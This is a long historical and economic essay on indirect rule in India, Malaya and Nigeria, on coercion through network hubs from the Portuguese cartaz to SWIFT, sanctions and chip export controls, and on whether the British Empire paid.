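In 1798 the Nizam of Hyderabad, who had wanted British troops to use against his Indian enemies, got a permanent force of them from the East India Company. In return he agreed to pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for it and to dismiss the French officers who led part of his own army. Treaties like this became known as subsidiary alliances, after the subsidy the ruler paid. The troops protected the Nizam from invasion and rebellion, but they took their orders from the Company and were the army most able to remove him.

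A ruler owed the subsidy even when the harvest was poor, and if he fell behind, he could settle by giving up land. Suppose a ruler collects 10 million rupees a year and owes 2.5 million for his British troops. If he hands over districts that yield that much, he is no poorer at first. But the Company now governs those districts and keeps any later growth in their revenue, while he has fewer people to tax or recruit. The Nizam made such a bargain in 1800, giving up land he had recently gained from Mysore.

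*Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010) classifies 269 present-day districts as former British territory. The British conquered 176 of them, but Indian rulers ceded or granted another 61, usually because they could not pay debts or tribute.

By 1818 the Company was strong enough to forbid the remaining princes to declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without its permission. Many also paid it tribute of up to 28 per cent of their state's revenue. After the rebellion of 1857, in which many princes had helped the British, the Crown promised to annex no more of their land. In 1910 Britain recognised about 680 princely states, which covered 45 per cent of the area of its Indian empire and held 23 per cent of the population. Hyderabad, the largest, had nearly ten million people. Others consisted of a few villages, and the least powerful rulers could judge only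 minor civil suits.

### Residents in the Malay states

In January 1874 a claimant to the throne of Perak, a tin-producing state on the Malay peninsula, accepted a British resident in return for recognition as sultan. The agreement required that the resident's advice be "asked and acted upon" in everything except Malay religion and custom. It also put revenue collection under the resident's guidance, which left the sultan with much less control than most Indian princes had.

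Perak's first British resident, J. W. W. Birch, tried to take tax collection away from the local chiefs, who lived on those taxes. In November 1875 some of them had him killed. Britain sent troops, hanged several of the men responsible and exiled the sultan, but did not annex the state. Hugh Low, who became resident in 1877, gave chiefs official posts and a share of the revenue, and consulted them in a state council.

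Low's methods kept the peace while British officials took over more of the government. By 1896, when Britain combined Perak and three neighbouring states into a federation, these officials ran most of the administration. The sultans remained formally sovereign but decided little beyond religion and custom. A protectorate could thus come close to direct rule without annexation.

### Lugard's Northern Nigeria

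Frederick Lugard, who had commanded the East Africa Company's expedition to Uganda, became high commissioner of Northern Nigeria when the Crown took over from the Royal Niger Company in 1900. Much of the territory belonged to Muslim emirates that acknowledged the authority of the Sultan of Sokoto and had their own judges and tax collectors. By 1903 Lugard's troops had conquered Kano and Sokoto. He replaced rulers who had resisted, usually with members of the same ruling families, and told the new rulers that they held office by British appointment.

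The emirs' officials went on collecting taxes, but the colonial government took a share, commonly about half in the early years. From around 1911, the rest went into a native treasury in each emirate. The treasury paid the emir a fixed salary and funded judges, police and local works. The emir could no longer treat the whole revenue as his own, and he needed the resident's approval for his budget.

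In the native courts, Muslim judges still applied Islamic law and leading emirs could try serious crimes, but a British official could review the cases and the governor had to approve any death sentence. Most people therefore dealt with the same kinds of officials as before the conquest, though these officials now depended on British consent.

Indirect rule took very few British officials. In the late 1930s all of Nigeria had a little under 400 British administrative officers for about 20 million people, or roughly one for every 50,000. But a low number of officials does not by itself show that rule was indirect. The Indian Civil Service, the senior administration of directly ruled India, had little more than 1,000 members for well over 200 million people. It depended on a huge staff of Indian clerks, policemen and tax collectors, much as Lugard depended on the emirs' staff. However, the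 Indian staff worked for British superiors who could transfer or dismiss them, while an emir's officials worked for the emir.

### What the resident could not see

A ruler knew which villages could afford more tax and which nobles were plotting, and the resident often learned this from the ruler's own courtiers. If bandits robbed a caravan, the ruler might have done his best to stop them, neglected the road, or taken a share of the loot. He could also collect more tax than he reported or secretly prepare a revolt.

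British protection could make local rulers govern worse. Thomas Munro, a Company official with long experience of southern India, warned in 1817 that a subsidiary force tended to make a government "weak and oppressive". Before, a palace coup, a rebellion or a conquering neighbour could remove a bad ruler, but British troops now protected him from all three. If he was to govern well, the British themselves would have to threaten to remove him.

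Britain could depose local rulers, as it did in Baroda, in western India, in 1875. After the British resident accused Baroda's ruler, Malhar Rao, of trying to poison him, Britain appointed a commission of inquiry. Its three British members thought the ruler guilty, but the three Indian members did not. The British government deposed him anyway, for misgovernment, and chose a twelve-year-old relative to succeed him. The boy grew up to be a noted reformer, and by 1892 Baroda had introduced compulsory primary education, long before nearby provinces under direct rule did.

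The deposition in Baroda was not unusual. Iyer finds that 21 of 71 princely states had a ruler deposed between 1858 and 1947. British officials faced much milder penalties. They were promoted by seniority, and the usual punishment for a bad official was a transfer to another district.

### Why interventions recur

Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012), in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, model this problem mathematically. A dominant power wants a local ruler to prevent disturbances such as riots, raids or tax evasion. The ruler is better at this than the power is, but it requires effort from him. The power can observe the disturbances but not his effort.

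In each period the power either leaves the ruler to suppress disturbances or intervenes to suppress them itself, choosing how much force to use. In the model, direct control means using the level of force that best suppresses disturbances, given its cost. Any force beyond that is purely a punishment, which harms the ruler and costs the power money without preventing anything.

Both sides would be better off if the local ruler worked to prevent disturbances and the outside power did not intervene. But if the power never intervened, the ruler could neglect this work and blame the disturbances on bad luck. The power therefore has to punish large disturbances, even though they sometimes occur under a diligent ruler.

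Suppose trying to prevent raids costs a frontier chief 3 a year. A serious raid occurs in 10 per cent of years if he tries and 40 per cent if he does not. The imperial power can make trying worthwhile by responding to every serious raid with a punishment that costs him 10, because neglect raises his chance of punishment by 30 percentage points and 30 per cent of 10 is 3. Alternatively, it can punish only the worst raids, which occur in 2 per cent of years if he tries and 12 per cent if he does not. The punishment must then cost him 30, but a chief who tries suffers it in 2 per cent of years instead of 10 per cent.

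A harsher punishment is therefore better for both sides, as long as the local ruler believes the threat. But the power cannot make binding promises. If it could, it would threaten a harsh intervention that never ended. Once it had intervened, though, it would rather switch to ordinary direct control than pay for extra force forever. It will pay for extra force only if it expects the ruler to cooperate again afterwards, so the intervention has to end. Cooperation then resumes until the next large disturbance.

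In the long run, the model's ruler always makes an effort when the foreign power leaves him in charge. The power is therefore punishing him for bad luck whenever it intervenes, but he would stop trying if it didn't intervene.

The same reasoning sets how severe the interventions are and how long they last. More severe ones must be shorter, because the power will bear a high cost only if cooperation returns soon. The best level of force satisfies

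*cost to the power of more force ÷ harm to the ruler = cost to the power of a longer stay ÷ harm to the ruler.*

For example, one more unit of force might cause a loss of 1 for the power and 2 for the ruler, while an extra month of occupation causes a loss of 3 for each. Force then hurts the ruler more for each unit the power loses, so the power should use more force and leave earlier. Each additional unit of force does less harm than the last, and the power should stop adding force when the ratio of the ruler's loss to its own is the same for force as for occupation.

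In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, if preventing disturbances becomes harder for the ruler, perhaps because his own supporters sympathise with the rebels, interventions become harsher, more frequent and shorter. If using force becomes less burdensome for the intervening power, or disturbances hurt it more, interventions become harsher but less frequent, and may be longer or shorter.

The power can also pay the ruler for keeping order. If both sides care enough about the future, a run of quiet years can lead to a lasting arrangement based on payments alone. The power can also replace the ruler, and when that is easy enough, it should always do so instead of using force to punish him. This fits India after 1858, where a deposed prince usually had a son, brother or cousin who could take over.

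The model's main historical examples are early imperial Rome, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars. Rome held its long frontiers with fewer than 30 legions for most of the period, partly by leaving much of the policing to client kings and tribes, and it sent punitive expeditions when they failed. These cases fit the pattern the model predicts, but they are a weak test of it, because repeated and brutal interventions would also occur if a power was vengeful or kept underestimating its opponents. A stronger test would be whether harsher interventions were also shorter.

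Another assumption of the model is that the local ruler always governs better than the outside power. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a working paper on armed groups in eastern Congo, finds that this advantage can fade. The groups at first governed villages through the local chiefs, who helped make them legitimate. Over time, the groups collected more of the taxes themselves and took over settling disputes from the chiefs. The British did something similar in Perak.

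Spain began with indirect rule in Mexico, according to Garfias and Sellars (2017). It established control quickly by giving Spanish colonists the right to take taxes and labour from local people, then moved to direct rule over the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Garfias and Sellars link the timing of that change to shifts in population.

### Why stronger states more often kept their rulers

*An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring et al., 2011) argues that the more centralised a weaker society already is, the more authority the dominant power tends to leave with it, even though the strongest states might seem the most dangerous to preserve. Naseemullah and Staniland (2017) summarise the reasoning as the "conservation of institutions", meaning that conquerors make use of the political order they find.

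In a centralised state, an agreement with one ruler can bring in taxes from thousands of villages. Where each village governs itself, the dominant power must bargain with each one, build its own administration or create chiefs. This theory also applies to informal empire.

Evidence from Africa supports the theory for Britain but not for France. In a 2020 study, summarised in *How Empire Type and Precolonial Power Shaped Local Rule in Africa*, Carl Müller-Crepon finds that the British left more power with local authorities where centralised states had existed before colonial rule, but the French did not. A colonial power could therefore rule through an existing state but did not have to.

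In India, Britain annexed even the Punjab, one of the strongest states in the region, after two wars against it. The value of the land also influenced where Britain annexed. Iyer finds that annexed districts averaged about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, compared with about 1,080 in the princely states, and had less barren or rocky ground. Land tax was the government's largest source of revenue, so fertile districts were worth governing directly.

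### Rulers who died without heirs

This preference for good land makes it hard to tell what effect direct rule had. Former British districts had higher crop yields than former princely districts long after independence, but they might have had higher yields under any government.

Iyer avoids this problem by using an unusual policy. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, refused to recognise adopted heirs and claimed any princely state whose ruler died without a natural one. His predecessors had usually accepted adoptions. Eight states in the study lost a ruler this way during his term, and Britain annexed four of them: Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur. The other four were not annexed, for reasons outside Dalhousie's control. In one case, the Company's directors overruled him.

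Whether a prince had a son should have had little to do with how many roads his state would have in 1991. The study therefore leaves out territory annexed before 1848 and compares districts where a ruler died heirless under Dalhousie with the rest. Because some heirless states escaped annexation and Britain annexed others for different reasons, the difference has to be scaled up:

*effect of direct rule = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the chance of annexation.*

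After adjusting for geography, the share of villages with a good road was 13.4 percentage points lower in the heirless districts. These districts were 67 percentage points more likely to have come under British rule. Dividing 13.4 by 0.67 suggests that British rule lowered the share of villages with a good road by about 20 points.

*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) repeats the analysis with later censuses. The table combines the results of the two studies, with effects in percentage points.

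| Villages with | Average share, 1981 and 1991 | Effect of direct rule, 1981 and 1991 | Effect in 2001 | Effect in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A middle school | 24.9% | −9.1 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| A small clinic (health subcentre) | 7.5% | −5.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| A good road | 43.4% | −19.8 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

Relative to the average, the effects for 1981 and 1991 are 37 per cent fewer villages with middle schools, 70 per cent fewer with clinics and 46 per cent fewer with good roads. The advantage in crop yields disappears with this method, which suggests that Britain chose better farmland rather than making it more productive.

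None of the estimates for 2001 and 2011 is statistically significant. Iyer and Weir conclude that the gaps had closed by 2001 and credit Indian programmes aimed at poorly served areas. Their figures support that conclusion better for 2011 than for 2001, when the estimate for middle schools was almost as large as before but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The original result rests on a small number of deaths. Iyer checked it against rulers who died heirless between 1858 and 1884, when Britain no longer annexed their states, and found no clear effect on public services overall. This makes it less likely that succession crises caused the gaps. But when she compared only districts within the same modern Indian state, the 13.4-point difference in roads shrank to 2.5 points. The smaller difference is still statistically significant, but much of the original one may reflect the location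 of the four annexed states, so the evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

Lower taxes cannot explain why the princely states did better, because the states collected 3.42 rupees a head in the 1890s, compared with 2.47 in British India. Iyer attributes the difference to the princes' incentives, since a prince expected to rule for decades and could lose his throne for governing badly. By contrast, two-thirds of the district officers in British India in 1936 had been in their posts for less than a year. States where Britain had deposed a ruler had no clear advantage over British districts, so the benefit seems to have come from the better-run states.

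The opposite argument is also plausible. *Indirect rule and public goods provision*, which compares villages on either side of former boundaries in Karnataka, reasons that princes had little incentive to provide services because Britain guaranteed their position. British officials had more reason to provide them because they feared unrest and the loss of territory. This is close to Munro's complaint, though princes' incentives probably varied with how seriously they took the threat of removal.

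Studies of other outcomes disagree about which kind of rule left India better off. Iyer and Weir cite one study that finds faster growth in formerly princely areas, and others that find more private investment and less land and caste inequality in formerly British areas. In *Colonial Origins of Maoist Insurgency in India*, Mukherjee finds that early Maoist control in the 1980s and 1990s was concentrated partly in former princely territory, though other researchers dispute the connection.

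### Despotic chiefs and invented ones

Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political scientist, made the best-known case against indirect rule in *Citizen and Subject* (1996). He argued that British rule in Africa produced a "decentralised despotism". Before colonial rule, a chief who demanded too much might lose followers to a rival or face opposition from a council of elders. Colonial governments removed much of that risk by backing chiefs with police. They also let chiefs make rules, judge those who broke them, collect taxes and call up labour. Mamdani thought many African countries kept this system in the countryside after independence, even where they gave townspeople the rights of citizens.

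Chiefs in the Congo's former rubber concessions were still less likely to have been elected a century later, which fits his argument. The Indian evidence seems to count against it, but Britain could depose a prince for misrule, whereas a colonial officer who needed taxes and labour might keep a brutal chief who delivered both. Iyer finds a similar contrast within British India, where landlords who collected the land tax lost their position only if they failed to pay the government. Districts under landlords had fewer public services than districts where the government taxed farmers directly.

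*State Building Lessons from the British Empire* (2021) takes a more favourable view, arguing that a colony ruled through indigenous leaders could develop politically in ways closer to an independent state. It draws on Margery Perham, Lugard's biographer, who criticised British colonial administration but proposed a path from it to African independence. The argument is strongest where the leaders already had their own following.

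In south-eastern Nigeria, the Igbo and some of their neighbours mostly governed themselves through village assemblies, elders and associations, with no chief who could give orders to a whole district. British officials appointed chiefs anyway, giving selected men warrants to sit in native courts and call up labour. Some of these warrant chiefs had little standing in their own communities and used their courts to enrich themselves.

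The government introduced direct taxation there in 1928, and late the next year a new count of people and property made women fear that they would have to pay as well. Tens of thousands of women protested, attacked native courts and demanded that the warrant chiefs resign. Soldiers and police shot dead more than 50 of them. In the 1930s the government abandoned the warrant chiefs and sent its officers to find out how the villages had governed themselves before.

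## Control of network hubs: sea passes, cables, dollars and chips

A power that controls a hub can put pressure on people in many countries at once, because their goods, messages or payments have to pass through a place where it makes the rules. A protectorate gave the dominant power influence over only one territory.

Portugal built such a system in the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. It had far too few men to conquer the countries around the ocean, so it seized ports where the sea routes met. It took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. It also attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, but failed to take it.

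### The Portuguese pass

Asian merchants who sailed these waters had to carry a Portuguese pass, called a *cartaz*. It named the ship and its captain, listed goods the ship could not carry, and often required a stop at a Portuguese port. Portuguese patrols could seize a ship without one.

The first passes went to ships from friendly Indian ports in 1502, according to *The Infamous Portuguese Cartaz* (2012). Banglapedia's *Cartaz System* gives the fee in 1533 as one pardao, a coin used at Goa, and reports that the passes brought in little money. The main income came from the customs houses to which the passes directed ships. Duty at Goa was about 6 per cent of a cargo's value until 1569 and 7.5 per cent later. At the earlier rate, a ship carrying goods worth 10,000 pardaos would have paid one pardao for its pass and 600 in duty. Customs revenue rose through most of the century and peaked in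 1609.

The passes also let the Portuguese decide how many Asian ships could sail to each destination. According to Banglapedia, this limit hurt Asian merchants more than the fee did.

Many merchants evaded Portuguese controls. Ships from Aceh, in Sumatra, carried pepper to the Red Sea by way of the Maldives, away from the main Portuguese patrols, and by the 1560s this route was again supplying much of the Mediterranean's pepper. Portuguese officers sold passes for their own profit. According to a complaint reproduced in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, Ottoman merchants traded at Hormuz despite a ban. They dealt in about two million in silver a year and paid no import duty, and the one export duty they paid brought the king less than 5,000 cruzados.

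Merchants also had to believe that a pass would protect them. In 1613 the Portuguese seized the *Rahimi*, a ship belonging to the mother of the Mughal emperor Jahangir, even though it carried a Portuguese pass. Jahangir stopped Portuguese trade at Surat and sent troops against the Portuguese town of Daman. The Portuguese could dominate the sea routes but still needed to trade in ports that the emperor ruled.

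### Britain's cables and the plan of 1914

By 1914, Britain had a stronger position in a much larger network. British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea telegraph cables. London banks financed much of the trade between other countries, and London underwriters insured a large share of the world's ships, including German ones.

Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* that the Admiralty planned to use these near-monopolies to defeat Germany quickly, in what amounted to a "controlled implosion of the world economic system". German merchants needed credit, insurance and news of distant prices, much of which reached them through London. If Britain withdrew all of these at once, German trade might collapse far sooner than under a naval blockade.

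Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables in the English Channel on 5 August 1914, hours after declaring war. But a financial panic had already closed the London Stock Exchange, and the government spent much of August rescuing the banks. British exporters wanted to keep their customers. Neutral countries, especially the United States, objected to interference with their trade. According to Lambert, ministers abandoned most of the plan within weeks and turned to a slower blockade.

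Historians disagree about whether the government ever adopted such a plan. *Failing to Prepare for the Great War?* argues that Britain had no grand strategy before 1914, and other critics find Lambert's evidence too weak. *The Fourth Fighting Service* (2024) falls between these views, describing the pre-war work as a "serious if unguided attempt" to think through how to use interdependence as a weapon. The obstacles Britain met in August 1914 matter whichever view is right. London's income depended on the flows that the planners wanted to cut. Lloyd's, the insurance market, told one pre-war inquiry that it would pay German owners for ships the Royal Navy had sunk.

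Britain gained more from monitoring telegraph cables than from cutting them. With its own cables cut, Germany turned to wireless and to neutral countries' cables, some of which ran through Britain. In January 1917 British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. He had sent it over an American diplomatic line. Its publication helped bring the United States into the First World War.

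### Why networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why networks like these produce hubs even when nobody plans them. New members tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections. A payment system also becomes more useful as more people join it, and well-connected members often learn more than others, which gives others another reason to deal with them. Once everybody uses the same hub, leaving is difficult unless many others leave at the same time.

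In 1973, European and American banks set up SWIFT, a system for sending one another payment instructions, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by what is now Citibank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In avoiding dependence on a competitor, the banks had created a hub that governments could use.

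A state with authority over a hub can collect information from the flows passing through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. The state can also deny others the use of the hub or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect".

Suppose there are seven banks. Bank H has a direct line to each of the others, A to F. The only other line runs between A and B.

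| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| C closes | The other six can still reach one another |
| H refuses to serve C | C can reach nobody; the others can still reach one another |
| H closes | Only A and B can reach each other; C, D, E and F are isolated |

H can see every payment except those A and B make over their own line. It can also ruin C by cutting it off, and it loses little by doing so, since H, A and B each lose only one partner. If C had already built a line to A, it could still have reached A directly and B through A.

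*Hosting is not capturing* (2026) argues that a foreign power has a chokepoint only where an essential flow runs through a single route that it controls. That is too strict, because a second route can be too small or too expensive to replace the first. But the rule explains why oil is harder to control than bank messages, since the international oil market, as Farrell and Newman point out, has many sellers and no single point of control.

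### The two conditions for using a hub

A hub gives a state power only if the state has physical or legal authority over it. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the European Union has the most direct authority over it. The United States also had some authority because SWIFT kept a second copy of its records in Virginia.

The state also needs laws and agencies that can use the hub. SWIFT refused an international request for its data in 1992, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT could not easily resist, and secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money. European politicians objected when the programme became public, but European governments largely accepted it in return for a share of the information. The EU had authority over SWIFT but no equivalent of the Treasury's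 sanctions office, and it needed its member states' agreement to impose sanctions.

A state can use a network hub to gather intelligence without also using it to cut others off, as the United States mostly did with the internet. About 97 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic travels through roughly 300 cables, and a large share of the world's data passes through a few American companies. The National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence agency, collected data from both. Michael Hayden, a former director, called this "a home game for us". But the United States rarely tried to make its internet companies cut foreigners off, because it had few legal means of doing so and successive presidents thought an open internet served American interests.

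### Iran in 2012 and 2018

In early 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance a nuclear weapons programme. A US Senate committee then approved a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU, which had its own worries about Iran, ordered SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks under European sanctions, including Iran's central bank.

Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, later insisted that any nuclear agreement lift financial sanctions, and Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. Disconnection must have added to the pressure, but its effect is hard to isolate. Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil, the United States was threatening banks that handled payments for it, and Iranians had elected a president who favoured negotiation.

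In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. European governments wanted trade with Iran to continue, and the EU opposed cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT again. SWIFT suspended several of them in November anyway, saying this would protect the stability of the financial system. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate payment channel called INSTEX, but it completed only one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

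Large companies left Iran and its oil exports fell steeply, but the government did not accept Trump's terms. From 2019 it exceeded the agreement's limits on enriched uranium, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with the agreed limit of 3.67 per cent. Iran's oil exports later recovered as small Chinese refineries bought its oil at a discount, often through intermediaries that did little business in dollars.

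### Russia's reserves

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies froze the Russian central bank's assets in their countries, which came to about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves. They also had several large Russian banks removed from SWIFT.

The rouble collapsed, then recovered after the central bank doubled interest rates and restricted withdrawals. Russia kept selling oil and gas at high prices, much of it to the countries that had frozen its money. The war continued, and Russia's economy shrank less in 2022 than most forecasters had expected, then grew in 2023 and 2024. Russia and China moved most of their trade with each other out of dollars and euros.

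Most of the frozen Russian money was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors around the world. The EU has taken windfall profits earned on the money and used them for Ukraine, without confiscating the principal. In December 2025 it extended the freeze indefinitely, but its leaders failed to agree on using the money for a large loan to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium feared that it might have to repay Russia alone. They decided that the EU would borrow €90 billion instead. Control of the hub let the EU deny Russia the money at once, but almost four years later its leaders had not settled the legal questions raised by spending it.

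### Chips and rare earths

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence, along with much of the equipment for making them. The rules also covered chips that foreign firms made with American technology, which mattered because the supply chain's hubs are in different countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States therefore needed help from allies, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on equipment in 2023.

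The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power but did not stop them from building strong AI models. The companies used stockpiled and smuggled chips, rented computers abroad, and bought weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. China also spent heavily on its own chip industry, and Huawei made more AI chips, though they were less capable than Nvidia's best.

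The American government later began to charge for access. In August 2025 it agreed to license one of the weaker chips, the H20, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from sales to China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent, and officials published licensing rules in January 2026. This resembles the *cartaz*, since the seller needs permission for the shipment and the controller of the route takes a share. But the government collects its share only if sales go ahead, and Chinese officials had already told companies to avoid the H20.

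China has its own hub because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports fell by about three-quarters within two months, and some foreign car factories had to stop production. In the following weeks the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software and other exports as part of a trade deal.

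In October 2025 China announced broader rules, similar to the American rules on chips, that would have covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. After he met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own export controls and reduced a tariff. The April licensing system stayed in force.

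China won concessions within months, which is more than the United States achieved with Iran after 2018. But it was asking for much less, since a government can remove an export restriction more easily than it can give up a nuclear programme or end a war. Its success also gave buyers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Japan began this earlier, after China interrupted its supplies during a dispute in 2010, and cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

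### What a threat of exclusion is worth

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this pattern into an economic model. A dominant power, which they call a hegemon, offers foreign firms a choice. They can meet its demands and keep using its services, or refuse and lose them. A firm will comply only if

*value with access − cost of the demands ≥ value without access.*

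The hegemon's power over the firm is therefore the gap between its value with access, before any demands, and its value without access.

Suppose a foreign bank earns 100 a year using American financial services and could earn 40 using only those of its own country. The United States can impose demands that cost the bank up to 60. If the bank's government subsidises a local payment system and makes banks use it for some of their business, the bank might earn 95 with American access and 70 without it. The United States can then impose demands that cost the bank only up to 25. The bank has become less efficient, but if the United States uses its full power, the bank keeps 70 instead of 40.

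Hubs make this choice harder because a payment system works better when more people use it. Each country that moves to its own system makes the shared one less valuable to everybody else, but has no reason to consider that loss. In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes the entire gain from its services, so every other country bans them and relies on its own. All of them end up worse off than if there had been no coercion and no defences against it. Clayton and colleagues treat this complete separation as an extreme case, but they expect coercion to push countries in that direction.

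The hegemon can therefore gain by limiting its own use of threats. If other countries trust the limits, they stay in its network, and it has more power over them than if they had left. In the model, international rules that restrain a hegemon can serve it by keeping other countries dependent on it.

Power also grows disproportionately as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. Under a standard assumption about how buyers switch between suppliers, losing access to a share of an input raises its cost by the formula

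*new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − share lost)*^(−1/(ε − 1)).

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one supply with another. If ε is 5, the formula gives these results.

| Share that the hegemon controls | Rise in cost after exclusion |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 111 per cent |

Reducing the hegemon's share of supply from 95 to 85 per cent nearly halves the damage it can threaten. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that a country uses. Almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. If their estimates are right, countries could gain much of their security by finding modest alternative sources for a few inputs, while keeping most of their trade.

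The model explains banks' decisions better than decisions to go to war, because it assumes that firms and governments accurately judge what they stand to lose. A European bank that earns far more in New York than in Tehran has an easy decision if it must choose between them. Russia's government evidently considered its aims in Ukraine worth more than access to its reserves, or misjudged what it would lose by invading.

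### Control over companies and control over states

The best evidence that hub power can amount to informal empire comes from America's allies. In 2018 European governments wanted their companies to keep trading with Iran despite American sanctions, but the companies left because they feared losing access to the American market and the dollar. This meets the test of a dispute in which one side had to give way. The sanctions made European companies follow an American rule about business that was legal in Europe. This resembles the reverse of extraterritoriality, which exempted foreigners from local law. A French parliamentary report, quoted by Farrell and Newman, noted that some people saw this as "a form of imperium in the domain of law".

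But this control covered a narrow set of decisions, and the United States exercised it over companies more than over their governments. Its influence on the governments of Iran and Russia was weaker still. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this use of networks as exploiting a position to gain "a bargaining advantage", which is less than control. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) notes that Farrell and Newman's theory does not explain how outside pressure travels through a country's institutions and changes its policy. Sanctions may weaken a ruler's opponents as much as the ruler, or make smugglers rich enough to support him.

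A customs receiver collected duties before they reached the local government. The Venezuelan custody account works more like a customs receivership than like SWIFT, because the United States holds the money. SWIFT carries only messages, so whoever controls it can stop a payment but cannot keep the money.

Hub power can still extract some wealth. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay American authorities almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, suggests why a hegemon might often ask for something other than money. The hegemon does best to take money from industries with little effect on the rest of the world economy, and to use its power over influential industries to change what they do. For example, when the United States pressed European companies to stop using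 Huawei's network equipment, each company that complied made the technology less attractive to companies the United States could not pressure.

The more expensive or risky it is to bypass a hub, the more its controller can charge. A merchant in the 1560s could compare the duty at Goa with the risks of the route past the Maldives. A Chinese company that wants an H200 can compare its price with that of a Huawei chip, though the Chinese government may decide for the company.

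## Did governing the British Empire pay?

Whoever controls a hub can charge for access without paying for other people's courts, roads or garrisons. Britain took responsibility for all of these across an empire that covered almost a quarter of the world's land by 1913. Economic historians have argued for decades about whether Britain got its money back, often because they interpret the question differently.

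Whether governing the empire paid depends on whether the question is about investors or Britain as a whole. The East India Company's shareholders received 10.5 per cent a year from Indian taxes, but that did not make Lancashire weavers any richer. The answer also depends on what would have happened without the empire. India might have become a protectionist republic, a French colony or a group of warring states, and British exporters would have fared differently in each case.

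The economic value of empire also varied by period. The historian Patrick O'Brien estimated that profits from overseas trade in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries could have paid for about 15 per cent of Britain's domestic investment, according to *Imperialism is not the foundation of economic growth*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank. In *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas*, O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura (1998) judge that empires had little economic importance for Europe's long-run growth during the free-trade years that followed, between 1846 and 1914. Colonies became more useful after 1914, when war and tariffs closed other markets.

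### Investors and taxpayers

*Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), by Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback, is the most ambitious attempt to draw up accounts for the empire, and covers 1860 to 1912. Davis and Huttenback collected profit figures for 482 British firms operating at home, in the empire and in foreign countries to test Hobson and Lenin's claim that British capital needed colonies.

Balachandran (1990) summarises the results in *Imperialism*, a critical review of Davis and Huttenback's book. In most industries, imperial investments were the most profitable until the early 1880s, then did worse than both domestic and foreign investments until the early 1900s. In the last decade of the study, they did slightly better than domestic ones. Only about a tenth of Britain's overseas investment went to colonies without self-government, so Davis and Huttenback thought that moving that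 share elsewhere would hardly have changed the returns.

Davis and Huttenback attributed most of the cost of empire to defence. Britain spent just over £1 per resident on it each year, more than other developed countries. Both the self-governing and the dependent colonies spent less per head than most comparable independent states. Davis and Huttenback calculated that Britain would have saved £0.63 per head if it had had no empire and had spent at French and German levels.

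Davis and Huttenback also counted subsidies for railways, undersea cables and the like, and the effect of British guarantees on interest rates. A guarantee made a colony's bonds safer, so the colony paid less interest. This saved the self-governing colonies about 10 per cent of their tax bill and the dependent ones about 5 per cent. Davis and Huttenback argued that these bonds competed with British ones for savings, so British borrowers had to pay more interest. With everything included, the empire cost £0.95 per head a year, or £4.75 for a family of five.

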